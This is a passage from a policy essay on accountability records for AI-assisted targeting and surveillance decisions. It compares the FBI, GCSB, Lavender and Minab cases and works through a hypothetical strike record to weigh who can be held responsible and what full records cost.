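The first question has the strongest experimental support. The second follows from research on advice, though none of those studies tested a record. The last three rest mostly on the cases, where records failed because nobody could say no, no outsider could read them, or outsiders read them and nothing happened.

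| Question | FBI searches for Americans | GCSB's foreign system | Lavender | Minab school |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Made before the act? | Yes, except through the filter | The agreement was; only one tasking had a recorded purpose | Unknown for the threshold | Yes, including a reported warning |
| Shows what the signer saw? | Mostly | No | Unknown | Unknown |
| Could the signer refuse? | Yes | On paper | Hardly, at 20 seconds each | Yes, for the commander |
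| Held outside the command? | Yes, by the Justice Department | Partly, by the partner | Not publicly known | Not as far as is known |
| Has anyone acted on it? | Yes | Only years later | Not publicly known | Software changes; no known penalty |

The FBI's log does best on all five, because its main failure, the unlogged searches, happened outside it.

GCSB does badly on almost every question, but its case looks like neglect rather than responsibility laundering, because the agency had to explain itself once Horsley asked.

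Kahn and colleagues think the early reports on Lavender, which said officers had only seconds to decide, were probably wrong. In their view, the system's use reflected the level of confidence that commanders had accepted. If so, that threshold matters even more, because it was a deliberate rule for which someone was responsible.

At Minab, the analyst's note and the reported database warnings came before the strike. Even an early, honest and accurate record may prevent nothing if the person who decides never sees it or can click past it. It is not yet clear whether the Minab records will hide responsibility, because Congress could still make the commanders explain the strike.

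### Two records of one nomination

Suppose the captain approves the warehouse on October 14, 2026, and the bomb kills the family upstairs. The command might have kept this record:

> Target 0417, warehouse. Human review complete. Approved. Capt. Hale, October 14, 2026, 05:52.

An investigator can learn from the record who approved the target and when, but the entry "Human review complete" could mean an hour's work or one click. The captain is the only person to question, and may honestly remember little about one building among 212.

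A full record of the same decision might look like this:

| Field | Entry | What an investigator could ask |
|---|---|---|
| Proposal | Ranked 37th of 212; score 0.71 | Who decides how many targets go on the list? |
| Threshold | 0.60, lowered from 0.75 on October 2 by order of the commanding general | Why did the general lower it? |
| Software | Ranking model 4.2; speech model 1.9, not tested on this dialect | Who fielded the speech model? |
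| Data dates | Last call October 11; satellite image October 6; facility record March 2021 | Why did nobody update the facility record? |
| Captain's view before seeing the score | "Unsure. Need to know who sleeps there." | What changed the captain's mind? |
| Warning | "Facility record over two years old." Cleared by Capt. Hale: "Recent calls confirm use." | Why did calls about rockets answer a question about residents? |
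| Alternatives shown | Strike at dawn; strike at 02:00 with a smaller bomb; wait nine hours for a new image | Why not wait? |
| Review time | Folder open 6 minutes 40 seconds; facility record not opened | Was that normal for the shift? |
| Dissent | Sgt. Ortiz: "Call of October 9 may say deliveries have stopped." Not followed: "No linguist until 09:00." | Who could have delayed the strike by three hours? |
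| Power to refuse | Captain may hold any target; held 2 of 212 that day | What happened to officers who held more? |
| Decision | Approved 05:52; sealed copy to the inspector general 05:53 | Does the copy match the command's file? |

The full record strengthens the case against the captain, who cleared the warning with a reason that didn't address it. It also leads to the general, the office that fielded an untested model, and whoever left the night shift without a linguist. On this evidence, the captain made a serious mistake in a system that other people had set up. The record prevents responsibility laundering if the inspector general can make those people explain their decisions.

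The record alone would not have saved the family. The sergeant's dissent was in the file before the bomb fell, and the captain still approved the target. A rule that a named officer must clear each warning would not have helped either, because the captain cleared this one. Someone outside the captain's shift would also have had to clear it.

A second signature would be a weaker remedy. Pairs tested on the flight simulator by Skitka's group followed wrong instructions as often as people working alone.

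### What a full record costs

Software could fill in most of the fields, including the scores, versions, dates and times. The captain would have to type a first view, a reason for clearing the warning and a reply to the sergeant. If that took two minutes per target, 1,000 targets would take about 33 hours, or roughly four officers working eight-hour shifts. An inspector who spent five minutes on each of 50 entries a day would need a little over four hours.

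Acting on the record takes longer than making it, because waiting for a linguist who arrives at nine delays the strike by three hours. That delay is acceptable when the target is a fixed building, as at Minab, but not when it is a launcher about to fire. A sensible rule would let officers skip the typed fields in an emergency and require them to give the reason within hours. The command would then have to count the emergencies, since officers might otherwise treat every case as one.

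Officers could also come to fill in the longer form by rote. After a few weeks, "Recent calls confirm use" might appear on 180 of 212 entries, and officers might leave folders open without reading them. Inspectors could look for repeated wording and compare the entries with what strikes actually hit. Judging officers on results alone would let them game the results instead. Tetlock and Mellers describe managers at the food company H. J. Heinz who earned bonuses for rising profits by shifting the timing of shipments. A command judged only on its error rate could likewise fill its list with easy targets. Checking both the reasoning and the results makes both kinds of gaming harder.

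Some people will write less if they think a prosecutor will read it. Officers might avoid recording doubts or hold back from targets they should strike, like the FBI agents who reportedly avoid searching. A rule against punishing anyone for a recorded dissent would help officers record their doubts. Holding back is harder to address, because a commander may reasonably fear that caution will get soldiers killed. The record should therefore include the expected harm from waiting.

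The most serious drawback is the risk to secrecy. The full entry reveals that the agency intercepts this number, cannot reliably translate the dialect and has no linguist at night. An enemy who stole a few hundred entries would know how to hide. Combining the material in one file also exposes it to more people than keeping it in separate systems does, and an ally that supplied some of it might object.

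The command could keep the sensitive details in their original systems and put only references to them in the record. It could also send the inspector general a digital fingerprint, a short code calculated from the file that would no longer match if someone altered the file. The fingerprint reveals nothing useful to an enemy, but it proves only that the file is unchanged, and an inspector who cannot open the file is no better off than the senators waiting for the Minab report. The inspector would also need a legal right to the contents, with a deadline that the command cannot extend on its own.

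The public could safely see some totals, such as how many warnings officers cleared, how many targets they refused and the median review time, because an enemy would learn little about any one source from them. Outsiders would have learned a good deal about Lavender from such figures.
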